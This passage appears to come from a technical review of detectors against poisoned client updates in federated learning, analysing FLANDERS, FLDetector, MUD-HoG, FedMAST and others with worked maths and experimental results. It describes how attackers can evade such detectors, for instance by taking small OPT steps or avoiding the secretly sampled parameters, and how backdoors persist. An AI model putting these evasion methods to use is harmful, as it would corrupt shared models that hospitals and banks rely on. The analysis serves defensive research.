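Without replacement, the server forecasts 0.9 × (0.90, 1.30) = (0.81, 1.17), which is another poisoned update. An attacker that keeps sending poisoned updates then gets a score nearly as low as an honest client's, while one that returns to honest training looks malicious. Gabrielli and colleagues want flagged clients to be able to return, because excluding them permanently would slow training.

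Leaving the poisoned update in place would also distort forecasts for other clients, since they all share A. Suppose the server assumes that B = I and that A is a single number times the identity, and fits that number to the two rounds in the example. The fit gives 0.91 with only the three honest clients and 0.86 when client 4's poisoned update is included. With the replacement it gives 0.93, which is closer to the honest value but too high, because the replacement makes it look as if client 4 had not changed.

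This side effect grows with the number of attackers. Suppose honest updates shrink by a factor of 0.9 each round, all clients' updates are about equally long, and the server replaces 80% of the columns with the same clients' previous updates. The fitted factor will then be about 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.98, so the forecaster will predict almost no change. If the server replaces them with the global model instead, 80 of the 100 columns in the history will be identical.

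Stand-ins also go out of date. In the table, client 4's honest update scores 0.0373 even with a stand-in, because the forecast starts from an update that is one round too old. When the attacker picks a new 80% of clients every round, as in the paper's most extreme experiments, a client's most recent honest update will be five rounds old on average. If the server flags an honest client by mistake, that client's genuine update also disappears from the history, which makes its next forecast worse and could lead the server to flag the client again.

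Someone who implements FLANDERS could easily miss the replacement step. The paper describes it in the text and the worked example, but the pseudocode has no line for it. The aggregation code on Unicamp's page also omits it, although a helper function there has an option for overwriting a client's last entry.

### Computing cost

Each iteration of alternating least squares inverts a d × d matrix and an m × m matrix, which takes time that grows with the cube of their size. The network that Flower describes for MNIST has 136,074 parameters, assuming one output per digit. For the full network, A would have 18.5 billion entries and take about 148 gigabytes at double precision. One inversion would need on the order of 10¹⁵ operations, and the server would have to repeat it 100 times per round.

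FLANDERS avoids this by using only 500 parameters, which the server picks at random once and keeps throughout training. This reduces the computation needed for the inversion by a factor of about 20 million. Flower estimates that an MNIST experiment without attacks takes two minutes on a computer with a high-end consumer graphics card.

The 500 parameters are about 0.4% of that network. Gabrielli and colleagues argue that this is enough because an untargeted attack should leave traces in all parameters. That is true of the attacks they test, but another attacker could change only the network's last layer. That layer holds about 2% of the parameters, so a random sample of 500 will include only nine or ten of them. The sample also has to stay secret, because an attacker that knows which parameters the server checks can avoid changing them.

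Checking every parameter need not be so expensive, however. The d × d matrix has a rank of at most 200, and for ridge regression a standard identity replaces its inverse with that of a 200 × 200 matrix. If Z contains the 200 past columns after multiplication by Bᵀ, and Y the 200 columns that followed them, then

Y Zᵀ (Z Zᵀ + αI)⁻¹ = Y (Zᵀ Z + αI)⁻¹ Zᵀ

The right-hand side lets the server avoid building A in full. The largest computation in each step then takes roughly d × 200² operations, or about 5 billion for the MNIST network, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. To reduce computation further, Gabrielli and colleagues also suggest using a theoretically faster inversion algorithm and fitting the model less often than once per round.

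None of this helps much if there are many clients, because the computation needed to fit B grows with the cube of m, however many parameters are sampled. It is negligible for 100 clients but would be a million times greater for 10,000.

### Secure aggregation

FLANDERS also needs each client's individual update. This conflicts with *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If client 1's update is 5, client 2's is 3 and their secret number is 40, the server receives 45 and −37. It can compute the sum, 8, but can't recover either update.

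Federations use secure aggregation because an individual update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it. With FLANDERS, the server sees individual updates and also stores them by client.

Clients could reveal only the 500 sampled parameters and mask the rest. But the server would then have to tell them which parameters it checks, and an attacker could send honest values for those and poison the others. Running the whole filter inside a cryptographic protocol or on tamper-resistant hardware would be more secure but add overhead. Krum and the median also conflict with secure aggregation because they need individual updates. For hospitals worried about both poisoning and privacy, this conflict may be a bigger obstacle than computing time, but Gabrielli and colleagues do not list it among the limitations of FLANDERS.

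## How do other detectors use a client's history?

FLANDERS learns its forecasting model from recent updates and scores each new update on its own. An older detector, *FLDetector*, derives its forecast from the way gradient descent works, and averages each client's forecast errors over several rounds before removing any clients. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022) designed it to remove most malicious clients so that a robust aggregation rule could cope with the rest. Other detectors use history more simply, through moving averages, running totals or reported losses.

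### FLDetector's forecast

FLDetector treats a client's update as the gradient of its loss at the current global model, as if every client took one step of gradient descent on all its data. When the global model moves, an honest client's gradient changes by an amount that depends on the curvature of its loss. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. If g_c(t) is client c's update in round t and θ(t) is the global model, then

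g_c(t) = g_c(t−1) + H_c(t) [θ(t) − θ(t−1)]

This is exact if H_c(t) is the client's Hessian averaged along the straight line between the two models. The server can't compute it without the client's data, so it uses a single estimate Ĥ(t) for all clients:

ĝ_c(t) = g_c(t−1) + Ĥ(t) [θ(t) − θ(t−1)]

The estimate comes from *L-BFGS*, a standard optimisation method that infers curvature from past movements. The server stores the last N changes in the global model, Δθ, and the matching changes in the aggregated update, Δg. Each pair shows how the gradient responded to a move in one direction. L-BFGS starts from the identity matrix multiplied by

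σ = (Δg · Δθ) / (Δθ · Δθ)

for the latest pair, and then corrects this first guess using the stored pairs. It calculates only the product of Ĥ(t) and the model's latest change, so the server never has to build a d × d matrix. The computation grows roughly in proportion to d, which lets FLDetector check every parameter where FLANDERS samples 500. But the server must keep the last full update from every client.

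For example, suppose the model has one parameter, most clients have the loss θ², and the global model moves from 1.0 to 0.8. The typical gradient is 2θ, so Ĥ is 2 and each forecast is the client's last update minus 0.4.

| Client | Last update | New update | Forecast | Error | Error if the forecast is the last update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Honest, with a more sharply curved loss (1.5θ²) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
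| Malicious, reverses its gradient every round | −2.0 | −1.6 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Malicious, sends 5 every round | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

With the Hessian term, both attackers have larger errors than both honest clients. Without it, the client that reverses its gradient looks exactly like the first honest client, and the second honest client looks the most suspicious. Even with the term, the second honest client has some error because the server assumes the same curvature for every client, which is less accurate when data are non-iid. Both attackers' errors shrink as training converges, because the Hessian term shrinks as the global model moves less.

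Zhang, Cao and colleagues give a proof that a client that reverses its gradient in every round has a higher expected score than an honest one, given iid data, FedAvg and a small enough learning rate. However, the proof mistakenly treats the attacker's previous update as honest, so it covers only the round in which an attack starts. In the example, a client that had just started reversing its gradient would have an error of 3.2, four times that of the client that reverses it every round. The conclusion may still hold for a continuing attack if the Hessian estimate is good, but with a much smaller margin.

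### From forecast errors to expelled clients

In each round, the server measures the Euclidean distance between each client's update and the forecast for that update, then divides it by the sum of all clients' distances. A client's *suspicious score* is the average of its shares over the last N rounds. With 100 clients, the scores always average 0.01, so honest clients' scores fall when attackers' distances rise.

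The server then checks whether the scores form more than one group. It rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and applies *k-means*, which groups values around their averages, first with one cluster, then with two, and so on. It chooses the number of clusters with the *Gap statistic*, which compares the tightness of these clusters with that of clusters k-means finds in uniformly distributed random numbers. If one cluster is enough, the server concludes that there is no attack. Otherwise, it splits the clients into two clusters and flags those in the cluster with the higher average score.

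This rule doesn't require knowing the number of attackers or assuming that they are the smaller group. But rescaling removes information about the size of the differences, so even small differences between two groups of honest clients could trigger the rule.

Once the server flags any clients, it expels them and restarts training. The restart erases the effects of earlier poisoning, which FLANDERS can't do, but also discards the rounds already completed. The published algorithm also stops checking for attackers at this point, so any it missed remain in the federation.

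### The 2022 experiments

Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested FLDetector with 100 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 300 clients on FEMNIST. Clients' data were non-iid, all clients took part in every round, and a fixed 28% of them were malicious. They set the window N to 10 rounds and started detection in round 50 because the first few dozen rounds could be unstable.

The FLANDERS papers call this untargeted attack OPT. FLDetector caught every attacker on all three datasets with each of four aggregation rules. The table gives its false-positive rate for two of these rules, and the accuracy of models trained with the median.

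| Dataset | False-positive rate, FedAvg | False-positive rate, median | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack with FLDetector | Accuracy without attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 18% | 0% | 69.5% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0% | 27.8% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 63.2% | 64.4% |

The higher false-positive rates with FedAvg probably arise because poisoned updates enter the average, which the server uses to estimate the Hessian.

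The other three attacks were backdoors. FLDetector did worst against a backdoor version of LIE on CIFAR-10, where it missed 36% of attackers and flagged 14% of honest clients when the server used FedAvg. A backdoor can still work if FLDetector misses a few attackers. On MNIST with FedAvg, FLDetector caught 89% of the clients that used a backdoor attack with greatly enlarged updates, but the final model still gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.6% of inputs with the trigger. When the server used the median instead, such backdoors almost never worked on MNIST, even without FLDetector.

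The experiments also test a version that forecasts that each client will repeat its last update, a comparison missing from the FLANDERS paper. Under the untargeted attack, this version classified between 11% and 98% of clients correctly, depending on the dataset and aggregation rule, compared with 87% to 100% for the full method. The Hessian term therefore makes a large difference. A version that scored clients only by the length of their updates did even worse, at 0% to 72%. Where it scored 0%, it had separated honest from malicious clients perfectly but flagged the honest ones, whose updates were longer.

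However, length worked well against the enlarged backdoor updates, correctly classifying 92% to 100% of clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, compared with 81% to 100% for FLDetector. These attacks are therefore a weak test of a forecaster, as is Gaussian noise.

In a test where malicious clients attacked for 50 of every 100 rounds, FLDetector could detect them only about ten rounds after the attack began. When the attack paused, their scores fell back to the level of honest clients' scores.

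These results support FLDetector as a detector of persistent malicious minorities. In CIFAR-10 tests with 10 to 40 attackers among 100 clients, its accuracy began to drop above 30 attackers for the untargeted attack and above 20 for LIE. The paper reports neither a test with a malicious majority nor a false-positive rate for a federation without attackers, and later tests found more false alarms.

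### Moving averages as forecasts

A cheaper forecast is a moving average of past updates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates*, use one for the aggregated update, not for individual clients. The server first clusters the round's updates by direction, drops the smaller cluster if the two are different enough, and takes the median of the rest. It then adds this aggregate, Δ, to a running average v:

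v ← βv + (1 − β)Δ

If Δ and v point in the same direction, the server takes a full step along v. The larger the angle between them, the smaller the step, and at 90 degrees or more the server skips the round. The server doesn't need to identify who sent each update, so clients can remain anonymous.

The check has a weakness, because v already contains the aggregate that the server compares it with. Suppose β is 0.5, as in the experiments, and v was 1. An aggregate of −0.5 changes v to 0.25, which has the opposite sign, so the server skips the round. But an aggregate of −10 changes v to −4.5. The two now point the same way, so the server takes a full step in the wrong direction. At this β, an aggregate longer than the old average always passes the check. Li and colleagues motivate the check with the extreme case in which every client in a round is malicious, which is when a large poisoned aggregate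 could occur.

With 34 of 100 clients sending updates trained on false labels, and 20 clients per round, the whole defence had an error of 1.5% on MNIST, compared with 11.1% for the median alone. However, the temporal check was not tested separately from the clustering.

STAR-FL, a 2026 defence tested against attackers that poison every third round, keeps a moving average of each client's updates. The server groups clients by the cosine similarity between their new update and their average (the cosine of the angle between the two), and flags the smaller group. As printed, the formula also mixes the new update into the average before the comparison, so an attacker that enlarges its update pulls the average towards that update.

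Tabassum and Wu did test the components separately, with 10% of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 6.5% of triggered inputs with only the temporal filter, 4.6% with only a filter that compares clients within the round, and 4.2% with both. A robust aggregation step without either filter achieved 4.7%. The temporal filter clearly detects something, but it adds little to defences that need no history. (Their text and pseudocode also disagree on whether the server removes an update when either filter flags it or only when both do.)

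### A cross-round check as a trigger

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a client's history only to decide whether a round needs closer inspection. Its detector, CustodianFL, computes the cosine similarity between each client's new model and the last global model, and between the new model and that client's previous one. If any similarity is below 0.5, the server measures every client model's distance from the last global model and removes those whose distance is more than half a standard deviation above the mean.

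Han and colleagues call this cutoff the three-sigma rule, but a cutoff three standard deviations above the mean would fail in their tests. Suppose four of ten clients are at distance 1 and the rest are near 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.52, so a three-sigma cutoff would be about 1.95 and catch none of the four. A cutoff half a standard deviation above the mean is about 0.66 and catches all four. But if ten honest clients' distances followed a normal distribution, the same cutoff would remove about three of them, so the first stage has to prevent the second from running when there is no attack.

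When four of ten clients were malicious, the first stage was right at least 93% of the time about whether an attack was under way. The attacks were random weights, all-zero weights, flipped labels and enlarged backdoor updates. A subtle attack such as LIE might not trigger it, because it compares whole models rather than the changes made in training. If a model has length 10 and training moves it by 1 at a right angle, completely reversing that change still gives a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the honest result. For attackers who know about the defence, Han and colleagues recommend a version that replaces the stored models with a reference computed from the current round, so it no longer uses history.

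### Running totals instead of forecasts

A forecaster can miss an attacker that behaves the same way every round. MUD-HoG, which Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, designed, avoids this problem by making no forecast. For each client, the server keeps a *short history*, the average of its last three gradients, and a *long history*, the sum of all of them. It goes through four steps:

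1. It flags clients whose short history points more than 90 degrees away from the median, to catch reversed gradients.
2. It clusters the remaining short histories and looks for the largest gap among the outliers, to separate clients that add noise from honest clients with poor data.
3. It splits the remaining long histories into two clusters and flags the smaller one, to catch clients that train on flipped labels.
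4. It looks for honest clients with poor data among the rest, using the short histories again, and gives them half weight.

The long history is well suited to detecting the small, repeated push described earlier. But an honest client with unusual data also pushes in one direction every round, so its accumulated update stands out too. FoolsGold, an older defence, also uses accumulated updates but looks for clients whose updates are too similar to each other.

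Gupta and colleagues tested MUD-HoG with 40 clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. As the malicious share rose from 12.5% to 47.5%, accuracy on MNIST fell by about half a percentage point. When 27.5% of clients were malicious, MUD-HoG identified those that reversed their gradients or added noise in round 4. This is the earliest possible round, because MUD-HoG needs three rounds of history and confirms a client as malicious only after flagging it twice in a row. It identified label flippers in rounds 4 to 6.

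However, MUD-HoG was only slightly more accurate than simpler rules. It beat the second-best method, which was Multi-Krum on MNIST and the median on Fashion-MNIST, by at most about 1.5 points. Step 3 also always splits the clients in two, so it will flag someone even if nobody has flipped any labels. The experiments don't show how often this happens, because every configuration included at least three label flippers.

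### Tracking reported losses

FL-LTD tracks a single number per client, the training loss it reports. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, calculate the relative change in client c's loss ℓ from one round to the next:

|ℓ_c(t) − ℓ_c(t−1)| / (ℓ_c(t−1) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The server flags the client if the change exceeds a fixed upper threshold, or if it falls below a lower threshold while the loss is still high. It then gives the client's updates less weight for a set number of rounds instead of excluding them.

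This approach needs very little storage, but it relies on each client to report its own loss, so an attacker can send a poisoned update and report a plausible loss.

The only test used five clients, one of them malicious, for 20 rounds on MNIST. Accuracy was 84% with FL-LTD and 41% with plain FedAvg. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the attack as false reporting of losses, but FedAvg doesn't use reported losses, so a false report alone could not have lowered its accuracy. The attacker must also have sent harmful updates, but the paper does not describe them. It is therefore hard to know how the result applies to the attacks used to test other detectors.

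### FLAegis does not use history

Like FLANDERS, *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) uses time-series analysis, but it doesn't run either of its two time-series tools across rounds. Instead, it treats the sequence of model weights as a time series. The first tool, *Symbolic Aggregate approXimation* (SAX), turns a series of numbers into a string of symbols. The second, the fast Fourier transform, breaks a signal into frequencies.

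The server applies SAX to the parameters of one client's update at a time. It flattens the parameters into a list, divides their range into 45 equal bands and replaces each value with its band's symbol, which amounts to a kind of rounding. The order of the list has no connection with time. In the implementation as described, the server could shuffle the parameters in the same way for every client without changing the cosine similarities it computes next. The server then clusters the clients by similarity and, if it finds more than one cluster, flags the smaller of two groups. It applies the Fourier transform across clients to help find the most common value of each parameter among the remaining updates.

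The paper's comparison of methods also lists FLAegis as using no historical information. FLAegis is therefore a similarity-based defence, and its results are not evidence for forecasting.

The FLAegis tests are still a useful benchmark because the malicious clients changed every round, as in the FLANDERS tests. The FEMNIST tests used 50 clients, of which 10% to 40% were malicious. FLAegis classified every client correctly under LIE, label flipping and a version of OPT. Under Min-Max, it classified 73% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious, and at least 97% when 20% or more were. With no attackers, it flagged about 18% to 24% of the honest clients.

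### Newer detectors that follow trajectories

FedMAST, described in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, September 2026), tracks clients' histories in more detail, though it targets backdoors. It reduces each update to 28 summary features, such as the update's length and how its change is distributed among the network's layers. For five of these features, the server records how far each client's value has moved from that client's own average, how much the value fluctuates and whether it has a trend.

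These trajectories only affect how the server ranks clients by suspicion and can't lead to a rejection on their own. A separate measure, which can flag a client by itself, tracks whether the changes to the network's middle and later layers keep shifting in the same direction relative to other clients' changes. The server starts using this measure only after the client has appeared several times. Like FLANDERS, FedMAST protects its history from poisoned data, but it does so by not updating the history after a suspicious round. Across six backdoor attacks, the backdoor worked on an average of 1.5% of triggered inputs, while accuracy on the main task averaged 94.8%.

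Other recent systems summarize a client's history as a reputation score. *FLARE* (2025) combines a score for how unusual an update is within the round with one for the client's behaviour over time. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) uses a moving average that gives the past a weight of 0.9. When 20% of the clients in a test began reversing their gradients in round 10, their reputations fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, while those of honest clients stayed above 0.85.

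With such an average, a client's reputation also recovers fairly quickly. If an honest round scores 1, ten consecutive honest rounds raise a reputation from 0.3 to about 0.76. Some attackers in the test temporarily recovered their reputations by sending honest updates.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the global model's history instead of each client's. The server creates synthetic data from a series of past global models and uses it to detect malicious clients. Detection improved with longer series, up to about 25 models.

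### Judging clients or judging updates

These systems differ most in how they respond to a bad score. FLANDERS drops the update but lets the client try again in the next round, whereas FLDetector expels the client.

| Detector | What it tracks across rounds | Forecast | What it judges | Cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLANDERS | Sampled parameters | Matrix autoregression | Updates | Keeps the k lowest scores |
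| FLDetector | Gradients | Last gradient plus Hessian term | Clients, permanently | Gap statistic and two clusters |
| Li and colleagues | Aggregated update | Moving average | Whole rounds | Angle of 90 degrees |
| STAR-FL | Updates | Moving average | Updates | Smaller group |
| CustodianFL | Models | Last model as reference | Rounds, then updates | Cosine of 0.5, then mean plus half a standard deviation |
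| MUD-HoG | Averages and sums of gradients | None | Clients | Angle, largest gap and smaller group |
| FL-LTD | Reported losses | None | Clients, for a set time | Two fixed thresholds |
| FedMAST | Summary features | None | Updates and clients | Median plus a multiple of the spread; a percentile for drift |

Judging clients by their history makes sense only if the same ones stay malicious. In the FLANDERS experiments with 20% malicious clients, about 89% of clients attack at least once within a ten-round window. Clients' average scores will therefore be similar, and expelling everyone who has ever attacked would soon leave the federation without clients. Judging each update separately works better when the attackers change between rounds.

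False positives also do more harm when the server removes clients instead of discarding single updates. FLDetector had a false-positive rate of 18% on MNIST with FedAvg, which means that 13 of the 72 honest clients are permanently removed, along with any rare data they hold. At the same rate, FLANDERS would discard 13 honest updates in one round, although it could flag the same clients again in later rounds.

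A permanent ban also achieves little where enrolment is open, because an expelled attacker can register again and start with a clean history.

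## How well does forecasting detect poisoned updates?

Gabrielli and colleagues tested FLANDERS on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each main experiment, 100 clients trained for 50 rounds on unevenly divided data (α = 0.5), and the server selected all of them every round. The attacker controlled 20, 60 or 80 clients and picked a new random set each round. The results for 60 attackers come from an earlier version of the paper, *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, 2023).

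With four datasets, four attacks and three malicious shares, there are 48 detection results. In 45 of them precision and recall were both 100%, so FLANDERS flagged every malicious update and no honest ones. The three exceptions all involve OPT with 20% malicious clients. (Precision and recall are equal in every experiment because the server knew the number of attackers and flagged exactly that many updates.)

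### The attack that got through

OPT searches for the most damaging update that the server's aggregation rule will still accept. The table shows how much harm OPT did to plain FedAvg when 20% of clients were malicious, and how many of its updates FLANDERS detected.

| Dataset | FedAvg accuracy without attack | FedAvg accuracy under OPT | OPT updates caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 86% | 63% | 13% |
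| Fashion-MNIST | 63% | 56% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 23% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6% | 1% | 100% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLANDERS did worse than flagging 20 clients at random, which would catch 20% of the attackers on average. About 17 of the 20 updates it flagged per round were honest. Malicious clients made up 20% of the federation but sent about 22% of the updates the server kept.

The filter did worse than chance, so many malicious updates must have been closer to their forecasts than honest updates were to theirs. This could happen if OPT creates a malicious update by taking a small step away from a model that all clients share. Such an update would lack the peculiarities that come from a client's own data, which are hard to forecast.

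FLANDERS caught more OPT updates on the datasets where OPT did more damage. It caught all of them on CIFAR-100, where the attack reduced the model to random guessing. Most of its misses were on datasets where the attack did less damage, but a loss of 23 percentage points on MNIST is still serious.

### Why more attackers are easier to catch

FLANDERS detected every OPT update on all four datasets when 60% or 80% of clients were malicious. Gabrielli and colleagues explain that OPT moves its updates further from the honest ones when more clients are malicious, on the assumption that the larger number of malicious updates will get them past the aggregation rule.

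Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its m − b − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest score. If all malicious clients send the same update and the attacker assumes that the server uses Krum, OPT starts with a large step and halves it until Krum would pick the malicious update.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Neighbours that Krum counts | Fellow attackers at distance zero | Honest neighbours that count |
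| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 78 | 19 | 59 |
| 60 | 38 | 59 | 0 |
| 80 | 18 | 79 | 0 |

With 20 attackers, the malicious update has to stay close to 59 honest ones. With 60 or 80, its Krum score is zero however far it moves, so OPT can keep its first and largest step. Krum would accept the resulting update, but it is also far from the forecast.

The perfect results against large OPT attacks partly reflect the attacker's poor choice of step size. An attacker with 80 clients could take the same small step as one with 20. FLANDERS would probably miss many of those updates too, and four times as many clients would be pushing the model in the wrong direction.

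### Effect on the trained model

The next table gives the accuracy of models trained with FedAvg, first without FLANDERS and then with it.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Gaussian noise | LIE | OPT | Min-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 20% | 18% → 86% | 12% → 83% | 63% → 62% | 34% → 85% |
| MNIST | 80% | 18% → 75% | 11% → 84% | 21% → 84% | 11% → 82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 25% → 69% | 10% → 64% | 56% → 58% | 16% → 63% |
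| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 24% → 68% | 10% → 70% | 19% → 66% | 10% → 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 10% → 38% | 10% → 37% | 23% → 28% | 10% → 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 10% → 33% | 10% → 32% | 11% → 32% | 10% → 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 1% → 7% | 1% → 5% | 1% → 5% | 2% → 6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 1% → 9% | 1% → 11% | 1% → 11% | 1% → 10% |

Where detection was perfect, the filter restored accuracy to roughly its level without an attack. The largest shortfall was on MNIST with 80% of clients sending Gaussian noise, where accuracy reached 75% instead of 86%. Results were similar when the server combined FLANDERS with robust aggregation rules.

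Small differences in this table mean little. The 2023 version also compares FedAvg with and without FLANDERS when there are no attackers. The filter then keeps all 100 updates, so both runs are plain FedAvg and should differ only by chance. Accuracy was 86% and 83% on MNIST, and 63% and 68% on Fashion-MNIST. Chance can therefore shift a result by around five points, and the tables give no error ranges.

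The absolute accuracies are also low. Without an attack, the model classified only 35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 66% in the FLDetector experiments, so it was far from fully trained. On MNIST, it reached 86%, compared with 97.6% in the FLDetector experiments. On CIFAR-100, FedAvg without attackers reached only 6%, while random guessing would reach 1%. Accuracy on that dataset can therefore show whether an attack stopped the model from learning at all, but hardly any smaller effects.

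The experiments therefore cover only early training, when the global model still changes a lot between rounds. That should make honest updates harder to forecast, so the low accuracies don't mean that the detection test was easy. But the experiments don't show how well the filter performs on a model that is nearly good enough to use, when an attacker might want to lower accuracy by only a few points.

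A smaller test on MNIST varies how many of ten clients the server selects each round. Two of the ten run the Min-Max attack. With FLANDERS and FedAvg, accuracy was 92% when the server selected all ten clients, 83% with five and 75% with two. The last case is a fairly weak test, because two randomly selected clients include no attacker in 62% of rounds. Gabrielli and colleagues don't give the accuracy without the filter, so it is unclear how much FLANDERS contributed.

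### Small gaps between scores

Perfect detection requires every malicious update in a round to score higher than every honest one. The published scores come from a separate run with ten clients, three of them malicious. These are the averages on MNIST, using the standard Euclidean distance and the *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the update and its forecast.

| Attack | Euclidean, honest | Euclidean, malicious | Cosine, honest | Cosine, malicious |
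| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 1.20 | 211.22 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| LIE | 1.35 | 1.86 | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| OPT | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| Min-Max | 1.12 | 1.51 | 0.79 | 1.26 |

For LIE, the Euclidean gap is only 0.51. Suppose every malicious update scored exactly 1.86 and honest scores were normally distributed with a mean of 1.35. In 50 rounds with 80 honest clients, the highest of the 4,000 honest scores would typically be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. For that score to stay below 1.86, the standard deviation would have to be less than about 0.14, which is about a tenth of the mean.

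That is possible. A distance over 500 parameters averages out many small errors, so chance alone might make it vary by only a few percent. But clients with very different data would also have to be about equally easy to forecast. The paper gives only average scores, so readers can't check how much individual scores vary.

The averages also do not predict the main results. For OPT on CIFAR-100, honest and malicious updates were on average almost equally far from their forecasts (1.18 and 1.19), yet FLANDERS caught all OPT updates on that dataset in every main experiment. On MNIST, the relative gap between honest and malicious distances was larger, but FLANDERS caught only 13% of OPT updates when 20% of clients were malicious. The two sets of experiments had different numbers of clients and shares of malicious clients, and OPT adapts to both, so the ten-client scores are a poor guide to detection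 in the larger federation.

### What the cosine test reveals about the forecasts

Gabrielli and colleagues conclude that cosine distance separates honest from malicious clients less well than Euclidean distance, especially on CIFAR-10 and under OPT. They measure separation as the area between the two groups' average scores over time. This measure favours Euclidean distance because it has no upper limit, while cosine distance can't exceed 2.

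However, the ratio of the malicious average to the honest one is larger with cosine distance in 10 of the 12 combinations of attack (LIE, OPT and Min-Max) and dataset. Cosine distance does much worse on Gaussian noise, because it ignores the length of the update. A proper comparison would need the spread of the scores or, better, precision and recall with each distance.

Honest clients had an average cosine distance of 0.79, which corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so their parameters pointed in a direction only weakly related to the forecast. If the server had predicted that each client would send its last model again, the angle would probably have been much smaller, since one round of training rarely changes a model that much. Some attackers may have passed the cosine version of the filter and corrupted its history, which would make these forecasts worse than those in the main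 experiments.

If the Euclidean version's forecasts were similarly poor, FLANDERS would partly be ranking updates by length. For an update u, a forecast f and an angle φ between them, the squared distance is

‖u − f‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖f‖² − 2‖u‖‖f‖ cos φ

When φ is close to 90 degrees, the last term is small and the lengths determine most of the score. Direction would still help somewhat, because the malicious updates were at even larger angles to their forecasts. A length-only filter would be a useful comparison, as it was in the FLDetector experiments, but the FLANDERS papers don't include one.

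The appendix to the 2023 version sets the regularisation factors α and β to 1 and describes this as no regularisation, although in the usual ridge formula a value of 1 does apply regularisation. If the experiments used that formula, this would explain how the server could fit the forecaster despite the missing inverse.

The test with fewer sampled parameters used only the 80% malicious share, where every attack was easy to detect. Repeating it for OPT at 20%, where the filter performed poorly, would have shown whether checking more parameters helps in harder cases.

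### FLDetector performed like random flagging

FLDetector's precision was 18% to 22% when 20% of clients were malicious, 59% to 62% when 60% were, and 79% to 80% when 80% were. Flagging the right number of clients at random would give almost the same precision. FLDetector failed to detect even Gaussian noise attacks, even though the FLANDERS scores for these attacks place a malicious update more than 100 times as far from its forecast as an honest one.

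FLDetector did far better in its own evaluation, where it caught every client using OPT on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In that evaluation, the same 28% of clients were malicious throughout. In the FLANDERS experiments, the attacker picks new clients every round. FLDetector averages each client's scores over a window, set to 20 rounds in these experiments. With 20% malicious clients, every client attacks about four times in 20 rounds, give or take two. An attack in the current round adds only one to that total, so the average is a poor guide to which clients are attacking now.

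Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge this effect and give a second reason: FLDetector uses one Hessian estimate for all clients, which works poorly with non-iid data. This second reason is plausible for subtle attacks. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), which proposes a rival method, also found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients, and attributes this to non-iid data. But an inaccurate Hessian is very unlikely to hide Gaussian noise of this size, so the changing attackers are the better explanation for that attack.

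But they may not be the whole explanation. A current attack still raises a client's average slightly, so FLDetector should have done somewhat better than chance against Gaussian noise, but its precision was only 20% or 21%. The timing may also have hurt it. FLDetector's original experiments started detection in round 50 because earlier rounds could be unstable, and the FLANDERS experiments end in round 50. The comparison also replaces FLDetector's clustering step with a rule that keeps the m − b clients with the lowest scores.

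Changing the attackers every round also helps FLANDERS, at least when they are a minority. Most malicious updates then come from clients that were honest in the previous round, so the forecaster only has to detect a sudden change. With a fixed set of attackers, it would have to rely on the stand-ins in its history.

When 80% of clients are malicious, this advantage mostly disappears, because only one in five malicious updates comes from a client that was honest in the previous round. The perfect results at that level suggest that replacing flagged updates works well, at least when the filter's first detections are correct.

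The FLANDERS papers test only cases where the attacking clients change every round. Their comparison shows that FLDetector is unsuitable in those cases, but it does not show which detector is better against a fixed group of compromised clients, which is probably the more common situation in a small federation of hospitals or banks. A fair comparison would run both detectors on fixed and changing attackers.

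### When did the attack start?

The attack starts in round 1 according to the paper's text, but in round 3 according to the caption of its accuracy plot. With 80% of clients malicious, the forecaster's first history would be mostly poisoned if the attack starts in round 1, but completely clean if it starts in round 3.

The published results give conflicting evidence about when the attack started and which rounds the averages cover. FLANDERS can't flag any client in round 1, so if the attack had started then and the averages covered all 50 rounds, recall could have been at most 98%. The reported recall is 100%, so either the attack started later or the averages leave out the first round.

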